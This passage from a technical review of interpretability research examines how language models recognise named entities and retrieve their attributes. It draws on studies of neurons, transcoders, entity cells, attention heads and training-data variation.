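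These results show that something like hashing happens, but not that it is the main purpose of the early layers. Nanda and colleagues favour a weaker version, in which the first layers mostly separate the names but also pick up some information about the sport, which later layers strengthen. They admit that this version is extremely hard to falsify, since it fits a smooth rise in the sport's readability but would also fit a sharp one.

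### The baseball neuron

Most of the lookup seems to involve many neurons at once, but neuron 6045 in layer 5 (L5N6045) stood out. It activates more for baseball players than for other athletes. Used as a detector of baseball players, it has an AUROC of 89.3%, where 50% is chance. It acts through L16H20 to promote "baseball" and suppress "football". Fixing its activation at the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which means the typical probability of the right answer fell from about 85% to 75%. Setting the activation to zero raised the loss to 0.559, a probability of about 57%.

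A neuron like this could be looking up the sport, or it could be amplifying a baseball signal that earlier layers have already produced. Its input weights have a cosine similarity of 0.456 with its output weights and 0.22 with the direction that L16H20 reads as baseball, so it partly responds to the signal it writes and does some amplifying. When the researchers removed these directions from its input weights, along with the one that separates baseball from the other two sports, its AUROC for picking out baseball players fell only from 88.7% to 83%. Most of this ability must therefore come from other information in the vector.

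That other information could still include an earlier, differently encoded version of "plays baseball". To rule this out, the team removed from each athlete's vector the part that lies in the span of all the other athletes' vectors. What remained should be unique to that athlete, but the neuron still detected baseball players from it with an AUROC of about 60%. The researchers initially saw this as evidence that the model looks up individual people, but later rejected that reading. If every baseball player's vector consists of a shared baseball direction plus a lot of individual variation, 1,500 vectors may not capture the shared direction exactly, so some of it would survive the removal and the neuron could respond to that.

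In ordinary text, the neuron responds to more than baseball. In news articles it activated in baseball contexts and to some extent for other sports such as cricket. In Wikipedia it also activated for "External" in the heading "External Links" and for part of the word "goalkeeping". It represents an attribute that many people share, so it doesn't show how the model recognises any one of them.

### Are there meaningful steps to find?

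After these results, the Google DeepMind team asked whether they should have expected to find an understandable mechanism. They argue that a network that purely memorises need not compute anything meaningful between its input and its answer.

Their argument starts from a distinction between two kinds of feature. A macrofeature, such as a vertical edge in an image, describes many inputs and could support a general rule. A microfeature, such as being Michael Jordan, describes a single input or a few closely related ones. A task is pure memorisation if the examples a model has seen don't help it predict new ones, except by showing how common each answer is. For instance, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers helps little in guessing Donovan Mitchell's team.

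In such a task, no macrofeature of the input helps to predict the answer. If one did, a model could use it to generalise. The intermediate layers can still contain macrofeatures, such as "the first name is George", but these don't explain how the model finds the answer. Anything else in those layers must be a mixture of microfeatures. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge and other values for everyone else. This makes it a small lookup table over names. The network's output is a sum of thousands of these tables, which training has adjusted until the right sport gets the highest score. On this view, the only complete explanation of the network is the list of names and answers.

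The argument is compatible with early, noisy versions of the answer itself, and the team found roughly this in Pythia. The sport becomes gradually clearer from layer to layer, with no other recognisable intermediate stage. The team also trained small networks to map pairs of integers to arbitrary labels, a task with no hidden regularities, and found these networks no easier to interpret.

The team acknowledge that recalling real facts isn't purely memorisation. Some surnames suggest a sport, and a name's cultural origin may too. They compare such tasks to forming English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but a speaker has to memorise "children". Facts about one person are also related. Anyone in the NBA plays basketball, so a model could save space by storing the league and deriving the sport, and "NBA player" would then be a meaningful intermediate step. In the test on Jordan, sport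 and league were among the pairs of facts whose neurons barely overlapped, which gives no sign of such a step. But one player is far too few to rule it out, and because the task covered only three sports, the model had little to gain from such shortcuts.

Memorised content may also differ from general skills in the weights. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* looks at how much a model's loss changes when its weights change slightly in different directions. Across a whole dataset, the directions that many examples depend on have higher curvature, while memorised content lies in flatter directions, where a small change affects very few examples. This could help researchers separate stored facts from shared computation without explaining the lookup step by step.

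### The name as a larger token

Nanda and colleagues propose treating the output of the early layers as a multi-token embedding. Researchers study the vectors in a model's ordinary embedding table, and the directions in them, without expecting to find an algorithm inside the table. Similarly, the first 10% to 20% of layers would assign each known name a vector, with directions for attributes such as the person's sport. Researchers could then study that vector and how later layers use it, while treating the layers that produce it as a black box.

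The analogy works only for names the model knows, because the number of possible token sequences is practically unlimited. It also doesn't make clear what happens when two famous people have the same name. The researchers guess that the model either ignores the less famous person or forms a combined representation and sorts it out later from the context. They are also extrapolating from one kind of fact about athletes, and they expect that recall with several steps or a richer structure may work differently.

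Nanda later called the project's results "fairly negative". He still counted it among the studies of factual recall he trusts most, though he admitted his bias, and he thought its method of deriving a probe from an attention head's weights was widely useful. But he felt the work had taken much longer than it should have, and he had seen little research that built on it. He mainly concluded that researchers should put less hope in fully reverse engineering such circuits and try other approaches, such as transcoders.

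### What transcoders have added

A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP layer. Researchers train it to predict the layer's output from its input using a much larger set of units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. The hope is that each feature has a clearer meaning than a neuron. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) shows how to trace the influence of one layer on another with them. If a feature with activation a writes the vector d to the residual stream, and a feature in a later layer reads along the vector e, the first contributes this much to the second's input:

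contribution = a · (d · e)

In a 2025 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers studied the question about Michael Jordan's sport with a related tool, a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can write to several later layers at once. Their 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. One path runs from the words "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general. The other runs from the name to basketball features, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Suppressing the Michael Jordan features had a large effect on the answer but a much smaller one on the sport features, so the two paths are largely separate.

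The results at the name itself were less clear. A feature in layer 1 already responded to the pair "Michael Jordan". The researchers also found features for "Michael", features for other celebrities, and features with several unrelated meanings, including one that responded more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. They described this as a complex set of mechanisms, as *Fact Finding* had, and grouped all of these features into one node of their diagram. The study therefore identifies some of the parts involved in the lookup, but doesn't explain how they work together.

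The same article gives the AND problem a general form, the parallelogram constraint, and shows a case where the intermediate steps make sense. When a model adds two numbers, no feature that reads the numbers directly can detect all the pairs that add up to 5 and no others, because if it activates for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also activate for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The researchers found intermediate features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9, which feed into features for the sum. There are only 100 combinations of final digits, and they follow a rule, whereas the equivalent for names would be a feature for each known person. That is the kind of microfeature the memorisation argument allows. A transcoder with millions of features has room for many of these, even if the model has no separate unit for each person.

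Cross-layer transcoders may also hide steps that the model takes. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaced them all with features in layer 1. The early "Michael Jordan" feature could result from similar compression, in which case the graph would leave out the interaction between MLP layers that Nanda and colleagues found. The Anthropic researchers also compared the effects of interventions in the transcoder-based model and in the original. One layer after the intervention, the effects were fairly similar (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

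Transcoders that imitate individual MLP layers can reveal early processing that other tools miss. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) studied questions in Gemma 2 2B whose answers depend on the year, and found time-related features in layers 4 to 7. Sparse autoencoders, which break down the model's vectors instead, showed no features in those layers for a question about the winner of the German basketball league. This comparison covers only one question and concerns how the model processes a date, not a name.

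Researchers disagree about how much transcoders add to an analysis of neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If this is also true of features that respond to names, researchers could trace some of them to individual neurons and test directly whether those neurons compute the AND or pass on the result of an earlier layer.

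## Is an entity recognised by single neurons or by many together?

A separate neuron for every known athlete would be wasteful, but a model could have one for each of the most famous entities. Neuroscientists have long debated a similar idea about the brain, the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one's own grandmother. Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* (2025) describes real neurons that respond to a concept in photos, text or speech, but each concept has many such neurons, possibly millions.

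Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for an equivalent in seven language models. They define an entity cell as a single MLP neuron that responds to one entity and writes an output that represents it. Mor Geva, who led the 2023 study of subject enrichment, is a co-author.

### Searching for a candidate neuron

The researchers chose 200 popular entities, including countries, cities, famous people and films, from a dataset of factual questions. They ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name.

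Neurons differ in their usual range of activation, so the researchers first standardised each value. From the activation a they subtracted the neuron's mean over 399 generic prompts, then divided by its standard deviation over the same prompts. They then gave each neuron a stability score for the entity:

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

Here z is the standardised activation, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over prompts about the same entity. The score is high for neurons that respond strongly and consistently. For example, a neuron with a mean of 10 scores 50 if its standard deviation is 2, but only 20 if its standard deviation is 5. A weaker but steady neuron, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, scores 16. The neuron with the highest score is the candidate entity cell.

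The score doesn't measure whether a neuron responds to only one entity. The researchers measured activations on the generic prompts at the last token, which in "The Eiffel Tower is located in" is the word "in", so a neuron that responded to every name could also score well. They also used only two prompts per entity, and acknowledge that this can make the result for an individual entity unstable. Two activations can be almost equal by chance, which makes the standard deviation tiny and the score very high. Interventions are therefore needed to show that these neurons matter for particular entities.

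### Suppressing and activating the neurons in Qwen2.5-7B

The clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. For 99% of the entities, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5. The two exceptions were "Power" and "Saw", titles that are also ordinary words.

Yona and colleagues tested whether the model depends on a candidate neuron by multiplying the neuron's activation by factors from 1 down to −3. They scored the model's recall on a scale where 1 is normal, using its performance with unfamiliar names as a reference. When they multiplied the activation of the Barack Obama candidate, neuron 10941 in layer 2, by −3, recall about Obama fell to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed a version of this test that required a substantial loss for the target entity without a general breakdown of the model.

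The second intervention tested whether activating the neuron is enough for the model to recall facts about the entity. In a question such as "Who is the spouse of Barack Obama?", the researchers replaced the name with "X". They set the vector at X to the average vector over many entities, then changed the activation of the candidate neuron. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens, a measure called pass@5.

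When the model saw the real name, it correctly answered 109 of 262 questions about the 131 entities that had passed the suppression test. On these 109 questions, activating the entity's own neuron gave a correct answer 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the average vector alone and 1.8% for another entity's neuron. Using several top neurons instead of one raised the number of entities that passed only from 41 to 42 out of 79.

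The same neuron also responded to different forms of a name. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" had neuron 10941 as their top neuron. "FBI" and its full form shared a neuron, as did "Paris" in several scripts. These are only three entities, but they show that at least some candidate neurons respond to more than a fixed sequence of tokens.

Yona and colleagues see the results as evidence for compact retrieval of an entity rather than purely gradual enrichment. But the activation test doesn't rule out enrichment in later layers. The Obama neuron is in layer 2, so 25 more layers can add facts before the model answers.

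### How much work does one neuron do?

Multiplying a neuron's activation by −3 makes the neuron subtract three times what it normally adds, so the total change is four times as large as if the neuron were removed. If the neuron supplied only a quarter of the signal that identifies Obama, this could cancel the whole signal. A large loss at −3 therefore doesn't show that the model depends on this neuron alone. Setting the activation to zero, or to its average, would test that more directly.

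The activation test has a similar problem. The researchers set the neuron to

m + α · (v − m)

where m is its activation in the average vector, v is its normal activation for the entity, and α is a strength. At α = 1 the neuron has its normal activation. Yona and colleagues tried strengths up to 200 and chose the best one for each entity, which they acknowledge may make the results look better than a fixed strength would. Suppose that 20 neurons normally identify Obama and write similar outputs. Amplifying one of them by a factor of 20 could then make up for the other 19.

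The average vector also helps the model, because it already represents a typical entity and the neuron only has to move it towards a particular one. As Yona and colleagues point out, the test doesn't show that one neuron can build the representation from nothing. Their measure could also count an answer as correct when the neuron has only made a related word more likely.

The 63.3% figure also isn't an estimate for popular entities in general, because the test excludes the 69 entities whose neurons failed the suppression test. It is even less suitable as an estimate for obscure entities, since Yona and colleagues report that reliable single neurons are more common for popular ones. The test also excludes questions that the model can't answer with the real name, which is reasonable because there is no knowledge to restore.

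The early layers also have too few neurons for every entity to have its own. Qwen2.5-7B has about 19,000 per layer, or roughly 114,000 in layers 0 to 5, and these layers must also process all other text. If the model stores information about hundreds of thousands of entities, most of them must share neurons.

### An entity or a word?

Some of the candidates are not specific to one entity. In the published list for Qwen2.5-7B, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same top neuron, which passes the suppression test for both. Japan shares its top neuron with the Empire of Japan, and Troy with Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, so these neurons may respond mainly to that word. The shared word can't explain every case, because Mexico and New Mexico have different top neurons, and the two forms of "FBI" have the same one despite ending differently.

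Using Trump as the control for Barack Obama doesn't show whether neuron 10941 detects the person or the surname, since the two names have no words in common. Michelle Obama would be a much stricter test. If suppressing the neuron also impaired recall about her, it would be closer to a detector for the surname than for the former president.

Many of the films and series have titles that are ordinary words, including *Cars*, *Friends* and *Up*, and the neurons for these three pass the suppression test. But suppressing a neuron that responds to the word "cars" in any text could also impair answers about the film, because the neuron might help the model process the title without representing the film. Early layers contain many neurons that help with detokenization, and this test doesn't clearly separate them from entity cells.

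### Weaker results in the other six models

The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top neuron as the base model for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 neurons passed the suppression test. This shows that the neurons persist through instruction tuning, but it isn't an independent replication, because the two models share most of their training.

In Qwen3-8B, the top neurons were again concentrated in early layers, but the interventions had weaker effects. The comparison of Obama and Trump was noisy, so Yona and colleagues also used London and Paris, which gave a clearer difference. Only 42 entities met the conditions for the activation test.

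Results in other model families were weaker still. The table uses a stricter measure of activation for whole entities, under which the neurons must restore at least 30% of the answer's normal probability and do better than both controls. The measure allows up to five neurons per entity, although in Qwen2.5-7B one was enough for 74 of the 75 entities that passed.

| Model | Pass suppression, of 200 | Also pass activation | Share of all 200 |
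|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | 37.5% |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 11.5% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |

In the four models outside the Qwen family, the top neurons were also generally deeper and more spread out across layers. Different forms of a name led to the same top neuron only 30% to 50% of the time. OLMo did best on activation, but suppressing a neuron in that model also affected the control entity. Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data may explain why Qwen2.5 stands out. No independent group seems to have replicated or challenged the results yet.

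### Recognition without entity cells

Models can distinguish entities well even when few entities have a reliable entity cell. Sakata and colleagues tested five models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which are close relatives of the two models at the bottom of the table. All five separated the entities behind ambiguous names well, with summary scores of about 0.8 to 0.9. Twenty dimensions are enough for the code they found, but each dimension is a weighted mix of the vector's entries, and many neurons can write to it.

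The Google DeepMind study of athletes in Pythia 2.8B also suggests a distributed code. The effects of neurons in layers 2 to 6 on different facts were almost uncorrelated, whereas if one of these neurons identified Michael Jordan, removing it should have damaged the model's recall of every fact about him.

That test left out layers 0 and 1, which contain more than a third of the top neurons in Qwen2.5-7B. But in Pythia, those layers are unlikely to contain a neuron that is important for a full name. The MLP in layer 0 receives only one token of the name, and the model can recall the sports of most athletes without the MLP in layer 1.

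Morand and colleagues found that removing any one of Phi-2's MLP layers after the first hardly changed a name's final vector, which also suggests that no single neuron in those layers is indispensable.

*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* reached a comparable conclusion for relations, such as the one between a company and its founder.

The 2025 study found that several neurons contribute jointly to facts with the same relation, and that none of them fully encodes a fact. Switching off the neurons for one relation could improve recall of facts with other relations.

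### Small groups of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's behaviour can depend mostly on a small group of neurons, rather than on a single neuron or a widely distributed code. They estimated how much each neuron contributes to an answer and kept those that contributed most. On a grammar task in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form.

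They also studied 50 questions that require two facts, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", in the instruction-tuned version of the model. For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with large contributions and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Dallas, one for Texas and one for naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state.

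According to their automatically generated descriptions, one of the two neurons in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, so neither is specific to Dallas. Together they could still help to identify the city, or at least its state. At another step, scaling a single neuron was enough to change the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. That neuron helps with a step common to all the questions, so the model can reuse it far more often than a neuron for one city.

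Yona and colleagues tested the same instruction-tuned Llama model, and only 5 of 200 entities passed both tests. Small groups of neurons can therefore steer this model even though entity cells are rare in it. As in the work on entity cells, Arora and colleagues chose the strength of their interventions, which ranged from −4 to 4 times the normal activation. The results therefore don't measure how much each group contributes at its normal strength.

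### How both accounts could be right

A neuron can help the model identify an entity without containing any facts about it. The Obama neuron could write a vector that identifies him, which many later neurons use to look up his wife, his party and his birthplace. Suppressing it would affect the model's recall of all these facts, while removing one of the later neurons might affect recall of only one. Yona and colleagues favour this kind of account, in which entity cells are access points to facts that the model stores in a distributed way.

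This account would explain how one neuron can restore several facts in Qwen2.5-7B, but not why the Google DeepMind team found no such neuron for Jordan. The reason may be that the models differ. Qwen2.5-7B is more than twice the size of Pythia 2.8B, and Choe and colleagues found other differences between Qwen and older models in the early layers. The interventions also differ, because replacing an activation with its average is much milder than reversing and tripling it. A neuron that supplies a tenth of the signal would have a small effect if its activation were averaged and a much larger one if it were reversed and tripled.

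Running both tests on the same names in both models would separate these explanations. For each name, researchers could set the top neuron to its average value, then the top 2, 5, 20 and 100, and measure recall on facts they didn't use to choose the neurons. If one neuron identifies the entity, replacing its value should cause most of the loss in recall, across all the facts. If many neurons identify it together, recall should fall gradually as more of their values are replaced.

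The names should include obscure people and pairs that share a surname, such as Barack and Michelle Obama. Researchers should also activate each neuron at its normal strength, rather than searching for the strength that works best. If a neuron restored facts about Barack Obama under these conditions, and removing it left recall about Michelle Obama intact, that would be much stronger evidence for an entity cell than the current results.

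## Does the model look up the same attributes whatever it is asked?

Once a model has identified Michael Jordan, it could look up every attribute it has stored for him, or only the one needed to answer the prompt. Under relation-agnostic enrichment, the model adds the same attributes at a name whatever the question is. The three-step account is relation-agnostic in this sense, since the relation only helps to select an attribute at the end. Under query-dependent retrieval, the relation determines which attribute the model looks up, and at which position.

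### What each account predicts

Three ways of presenting the same country show where the accounts differ.

| Prompt | What the model has read by "France" | Relation-agnostic enrichment | Query-dependent retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "France" | Only the name | The vector contains the capital, the language and other attributes | The vector identifies France but contains few attributes |
| "France's capital is" | Only the name | The same attributes | Few attributes, because the model looks up the capital at a later word |
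| "The capital of France is" | The relation and the name | The same attributes as after "The language of" | Mainly the capital, unless the model looks it up at "is" |

The vector at "France" is identical in the first two prompts, so only the third can show whether a question changes the lookup.

The vector at "France" may differ between "The capital of France" and "The language of France" even if the model looks up the same facts in both. Attention could carry the word "capital" to the name's position without affecting which facts the MLP layers look up there. If the lookup does depend on the query, Paris should be easier to recover from the vector in the first phrase than in the second, or French harder.

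### Names without a question

The Google DeepMind researchers put an example about golf before each athlete's name, which could have led Pythia to look up a sport when it reached the name. To check, they ran the model on only a start-of-text marker and the name, and applied the same readout to the vector at the last token. Accuracy dropped only a little, and some drop was likely anyway because they had selected athletes whose sport the model got right with the full prompt.

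Pythia therefore looks up an athlete's sport by default. But most athletes are known for their sport, and the model may not look up Jordan's college or shirt number by default.

Gurnee and Tegmark's probes extend the result to locations and dates, since asking for these before the name hardly changed the probes' accuracy. But this relation-first test only covers questions that match the probed attribute, and an unrelated question could still make the attribute harder to read.

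### How far back do the early layers look?

If the layers that look up attributes used very little context, they would do the same thing in almost every prompt. Nanda and colleagues tested a broad version of this idea on ordinary text by comparing a token's vector in a long passage with its vector after cutting the passage to the last few tokens. They subtracted the average vector before calculating the cosine similarity, because a component common to all tokens would make any two vectors look alike.

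With five tokens of context, the similarity was highest in the earliest layers, fell gradually until about layer 10 of 32, then mostly levelled off. With only the current token, it was much lower, even after the first layer, so the early layers use neighbouring tokens. They also use some of the more distant text, since the similarity was usually not close to 1 even with ten tokens of context. A cosine similarity of 0.9, for example, means that one vector accounts for 0.9², or 81%, of the other's squared length. The remaining 19% could contain a lot of information about the rest of the passage.

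Punctuation marks depended most on distant text, followed by common words such as "the". Less common words and word fragments, which include most parts of names, were much more stable. The researchers also report that adding "Mr" before "Michael Jordan" changed his vector only slightly.

This is good evidence that a question asked a paragraph earlier has little effect on the early processing of a name. It is much weaker evidence about a relation stated just before the name. In "The capital of France is", "capital" is two tokens before "France", well within the range that the early layers process.

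### Attributes that nobody asked for

If the model looks up Jordan's sport by default, later layers might extract it even when the question is about something else. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) found attention heads that do this. They wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations and ran them mainly on Pythia 2.8B.

Because a head's output is a weighted sum over positions, the researchers could work out how much each position contributes, through that head, to the score of a given word. Leaving out normalisation, the contribution of position k is:

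contribution(k) = α(k) · x(k) · W · u

Here α(k) is the head's attention weight on position k, x(k) is the vector there, W is the head's matrix, and u is the output layer's vector for the word. Chughtai and colleagues added up the contributions from the subject's tokens and from the relation's tokens separately. They called a head a subject head if, on average over prompts with the same relation, the subject contributed more than ten times as much to the correct answer as the relation did. They called it a relation head if the reverse was true, and a mixed head otherwise.

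Subject heads extract the same attributes from a name whatever the relation is. For example, one still raises the score of "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Chughtai and colleagues say that such heads "misfire". Relation heads respond mainly to the relation. After "is in the country of", they raise the scores of many countries, largely regardless of which landmark the prompt names. The MLP layers at the end of the prompt also favour words of the right type without singling out the correct one.

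The model can produce the right answer because these contributions add up. Suppose that, for the Colosseum's country, the subject heads add 2 points each to "Italy" and "Rome", while the relation heads add 2 each to "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then has the highest total, 4 points, although each group alone gave another word the same score. The model's actual outputs show traces of both groups. After "Fact: The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", its top three words were "France", "Belgium" and "Paris".

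All ten relations came after the name, so the experiment can't show what happens when the relation comes first. It adds to the bare-name test by showing that later layers pass on an attribute nobody requested, which would be odd if the model looked up attributes only on demand. However, if a subject head links Jordan to basketball in its own weights, as some of the heads that Geva and colleagues studied do for other subjects, the vector at his name may only need to identify him.

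The mixed heads are compatible with some query-dependent retrieval. They extract the correct attribute from the relation's tokens as well as from the name, so information about the subject must already have moved to those tokens. An MLP layer at "country" could then use both the landmark and the relation to look up Italy. Chughtai and colleagues observed this movement but didn't study it rigorously.

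### Is there a second lookup at the relation?

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relation Also Knows*, argue that earlier research focused too much on the subject. They repeated causal tracing on 1,000 facts, but added noise to the words that express the relation instead of the name. They then restored the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time. In GPT-2 XL, the effect of restoring a layer's output at the last token of the relation, which is also the last token of the prompt, averaged 2.23 percentage points across layers. At every other position, the average was at most 0.06. GPT-J showed a similar contrast. In Llama 2 7B, the effect was also largest at the last token but averaged only 0.06 points.

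Liu and colleagues also adapted the attributes rate to relations. For each relation, they collected 200 possible values from the database Wikidata, then measured the share of the top 50 words at the last token that were on the list. In GPT-2 XL, this share rose from the first layer to about layer 36 of 48, then levelled off. Removing MLP outputs at the last token lowered the share much more than removing attention outputs. The correct answer also rose in the rankings over the same layers. They conclude that the model accumulates attributes related to the relation and extracts the answer from them.

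The results show that MLP layers have a large effect after the name, but not that they look up facts about the subject there. A large effect at the last token is expected because the model's answer is read from that position. The word list is also chosen for the relation, not the person, so if the prompt asks for Marco Reus's citizenship, "Italy" and "Brazil" would count as much as "Germany". The relation heads and late MLP layers that Chughtai and colleagues describe would produce the same rise just by favouring countries.

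Liu and colleagues support their interpretation with a correlation of 0.97 between the answer's ranking and the attributes rate across the layers of GPT-2 XL. But two quantities that both rise with depth will correlate strongly even if neither depends on the other. A better test would count attributes of the particular person at the last token and check whether the MLP layers at that token add any attributes that attention hasn't brought from the name.

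### When the relation comes first

Several studies have varied the word order, but most measured its effect at the end of the prompt. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention to the last position, they found that critical information from the relation arrived there before information from the subject in both word orders. *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) compared the template "Given <subject>, the <relation> of this one is" with two that put the relation first, such as "Tell me that the <relation> of <subject> is". The relation still took effect before the subject in the relation-first templates, but the gap was less clear. This could be because the name's position had already absorbed some of the relation or, as the study suggests, because attention generally tends to depend on where a word stands in the text.

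In their causal tracing, Liu and colleagues added noise to the words before and after the name in prompts such as "The mother tongue language of Isabelle Breitman is". If the model used "mother tongue" to choose what to look up at "Breitman", restoring the clean outputs at "Breitman" should have helped. The average effect at the last token of the name was only 0.04 points in GPT-2 XL. However, this average appears to include prompts that start with the name, such as the one about Reus, where the effect must be zero because the noise can't reach the name. Restoring one layer at a time could also miss a signal that is spread over many layers.

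In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) used probes to look for the relation between two entities in four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They first showed the model a text with both entities blanked out, then the original text up to where the second entity would appear. The model had therefore seen the words that express the relation before it reached the first entity's name. After training on five examples of each of five relations, probes based on the separate contributions of the attention heads at the point of recall could tell the relations apart with up to 91% accuracy. Probes restricted to what the heads had taken from the last token of the first entity did substantially worse.

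The name therefore doesn't seem to be the main source of information about the relation, even when it could be. In one text about a bridge, the probe relied heavily on the words "crosses" and "bridge". But these probes classify relations, not attributes. A relation could influence which facts the model looks up at the name without leaving a signal that a probe with so few examples can detect.

*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) used activation patching on prompts such as "The capital of France is" in four models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters. One experiment replaced the vector at the last token of this prompt with the last-token vector from a prompt about the language of Japan. The model tended to answer "Japanese" when the vector came from a late layer, but usually answered "French" when it came from a middle layer, which means that the middle-layer vector had supplied the relation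 from the Japan prompt but not the country. At the best layer in each model, 79% to 86% of answers combined the original entity with the other prompt's relation in this way, and at most 11% repeated the other prompt's own answer.

Agarwal uses this experiment to study timing. By his main criterion, the relation controls the last token 10 to 16 layers before the entity does, though under a stricter one the gap can be as small as four layers. The result also bears on enrichment. The model had read "capital" before it reached "France", but it could still get "French" from the "France" position once the relation at the last token had changed. The earlier question therefore can't have limited the vector there to information about the capital.

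As with causal tracing, later layers could have looked up the language from a vector that only identified France. "France" is also an easy case. It is a very common word and usually a single token, so its embedding may already point towards "French". Only two of Agarwal's eight types of prompt, capitals and languages, concern named places. Most of the others are about grammar or vocabulary, such as the past tense of "walk".

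Agarwal also patched the name's position directly, replacing the vector at "France" with the one at "Japan" from a prompt about the capital of Japan. In early and middle layers, the answer switched to "Tokyo" in 90% to 100% of such cases. Both prompts were about capitals, so this can't show whether the relation had affected the name's vector. Testing that would require keeping the country the same and changing the relation. For example, researchers could take the vector at "France" from "The language of France is" and insert it at "France" in "The capital of France is". If the answer stays "Paris" with the same probability at every layer, the name's vector works equally well for both questions. If it shifts towards "French", the relation has affected what the vector contains.

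### Attributes stated in the prompt

Enrichment concerns facts the model learned in training. If a prompt introduces a new character with "Alice is tall", the model has to get the attribute from the text and store it at tokens after that first "Alice".

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, studied how Qwen3-32B keeps track of such attributes. After "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", probes could read both characters' traits from the tokens about Bob, along largely separate directions. But when the researchers asked which character was tall, only patching the tokens about Alice changed the answer, and patching Alice's trait on Bob's tokens had no effect. The model did use information about the preceding character to work out who came after whom. It can therefore use the same information for one question and not for another, even when that information is equally present in both cases.

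### Which mixed account fits?

Models can represent an athlete's sport after reading only the name, so they look up some attributes before reading a question. Relation heads and late MLP layers also raise the scores of suitable answers themselves, so the relation does more than select from attributes already looked up. The evidence fits an account in which the model adds some prominent attributes at the name by default, and the relation later raises the scores of answers of the right type. Subject heads may pass on a few irrelevant attributes, but these rarely become the answer because the relation doesn't raise their scores.

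How much the model adds by default is less certain. Looking up a well-known attribute at every mention of a name could be useful, since the text that follows will often depend on it. An obscure attribute, such as the year an athlete was drafted, would rarely be needed, so the model might look it up only after reading the relation. The current evidence can't rule this out, because most of it concerns sports, capitals, languages, locations and dates. Researchers could test this by ranking an entity's attributes by how often they appear with its name in the training data, then checking whether the rarer ones depend more on the relation and on MLP layers after the name.

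## What kind of training makes attributes readable at the name?

A model can reproduce a biography perfectly without linking the person's attributes to their name. Training rewards it only for predicting the next token, and it can use any earlier word in the text to do so.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, give the example of an invented person, Anya Briar Forger, whose biography gives her birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, in that order. To predict her employer, Meta Platforms, the model could use her name, but her birth date and birth city would work almost as well. The 100,000 people in the study have 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 possible birth cities, which makes about 13.4 million combinations, so the two together identify nearly everyone. If the text never changes, the model can learn to predict her employer from her birth date and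 birth city. It would then struggle with a question that contains only her name.

### One wording or many

To test this, Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on biographies of all 100,000 people. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on questions about the other half. Since the people don't exist, the models could only have learned the answers from the biographies.

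Trained on one biography per person, a 124-million-parameter model predicted the first token of each attribute in the biographies with over 99% accuracy, but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A 682-million-parameter model also failed, even after 1,350 passes through the biographies. Birth dates, which always came right after the name, were a partial exception at 33%. Forgetting during fine-tuning doesn't explain the failure, because a fine-tuning method that keeps the original weights and adds small corrections helped only slightly.

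The researchers then varied the biographies and used probes to test how early in the text each attribute could be read from the model. The table shows the probe's accuracy for the employer just before the first attribute of any kind. Guessing would score 1.5%. The last column averages all six attributes.

| Biographies of each person | Probe for the employer | Test questions answered |
|---|---|---|
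| One, in a fixed order | About 2% | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled | 21.4% | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, in a fixed order | 5.5% | 41% |
| One wording, in five different orders | 97.0% | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 99.9% | 96.6% |

In the first row, the employer could not be predicted with the probe until the word just before it, where accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The probe accuracy in the second row is misleadingly high, because the employer comes first in about one in six shuffled biographies. When the sentence order varies, the birth date and city don't always precede the employer, so the name is the only clue that is always available. Repeating the full name in every sentence, instead of using "she" or "he", had a similar effect. With five wordings in a fixed order, it raised the probe's accuracy for the employer from 5.5% to 98.1%.

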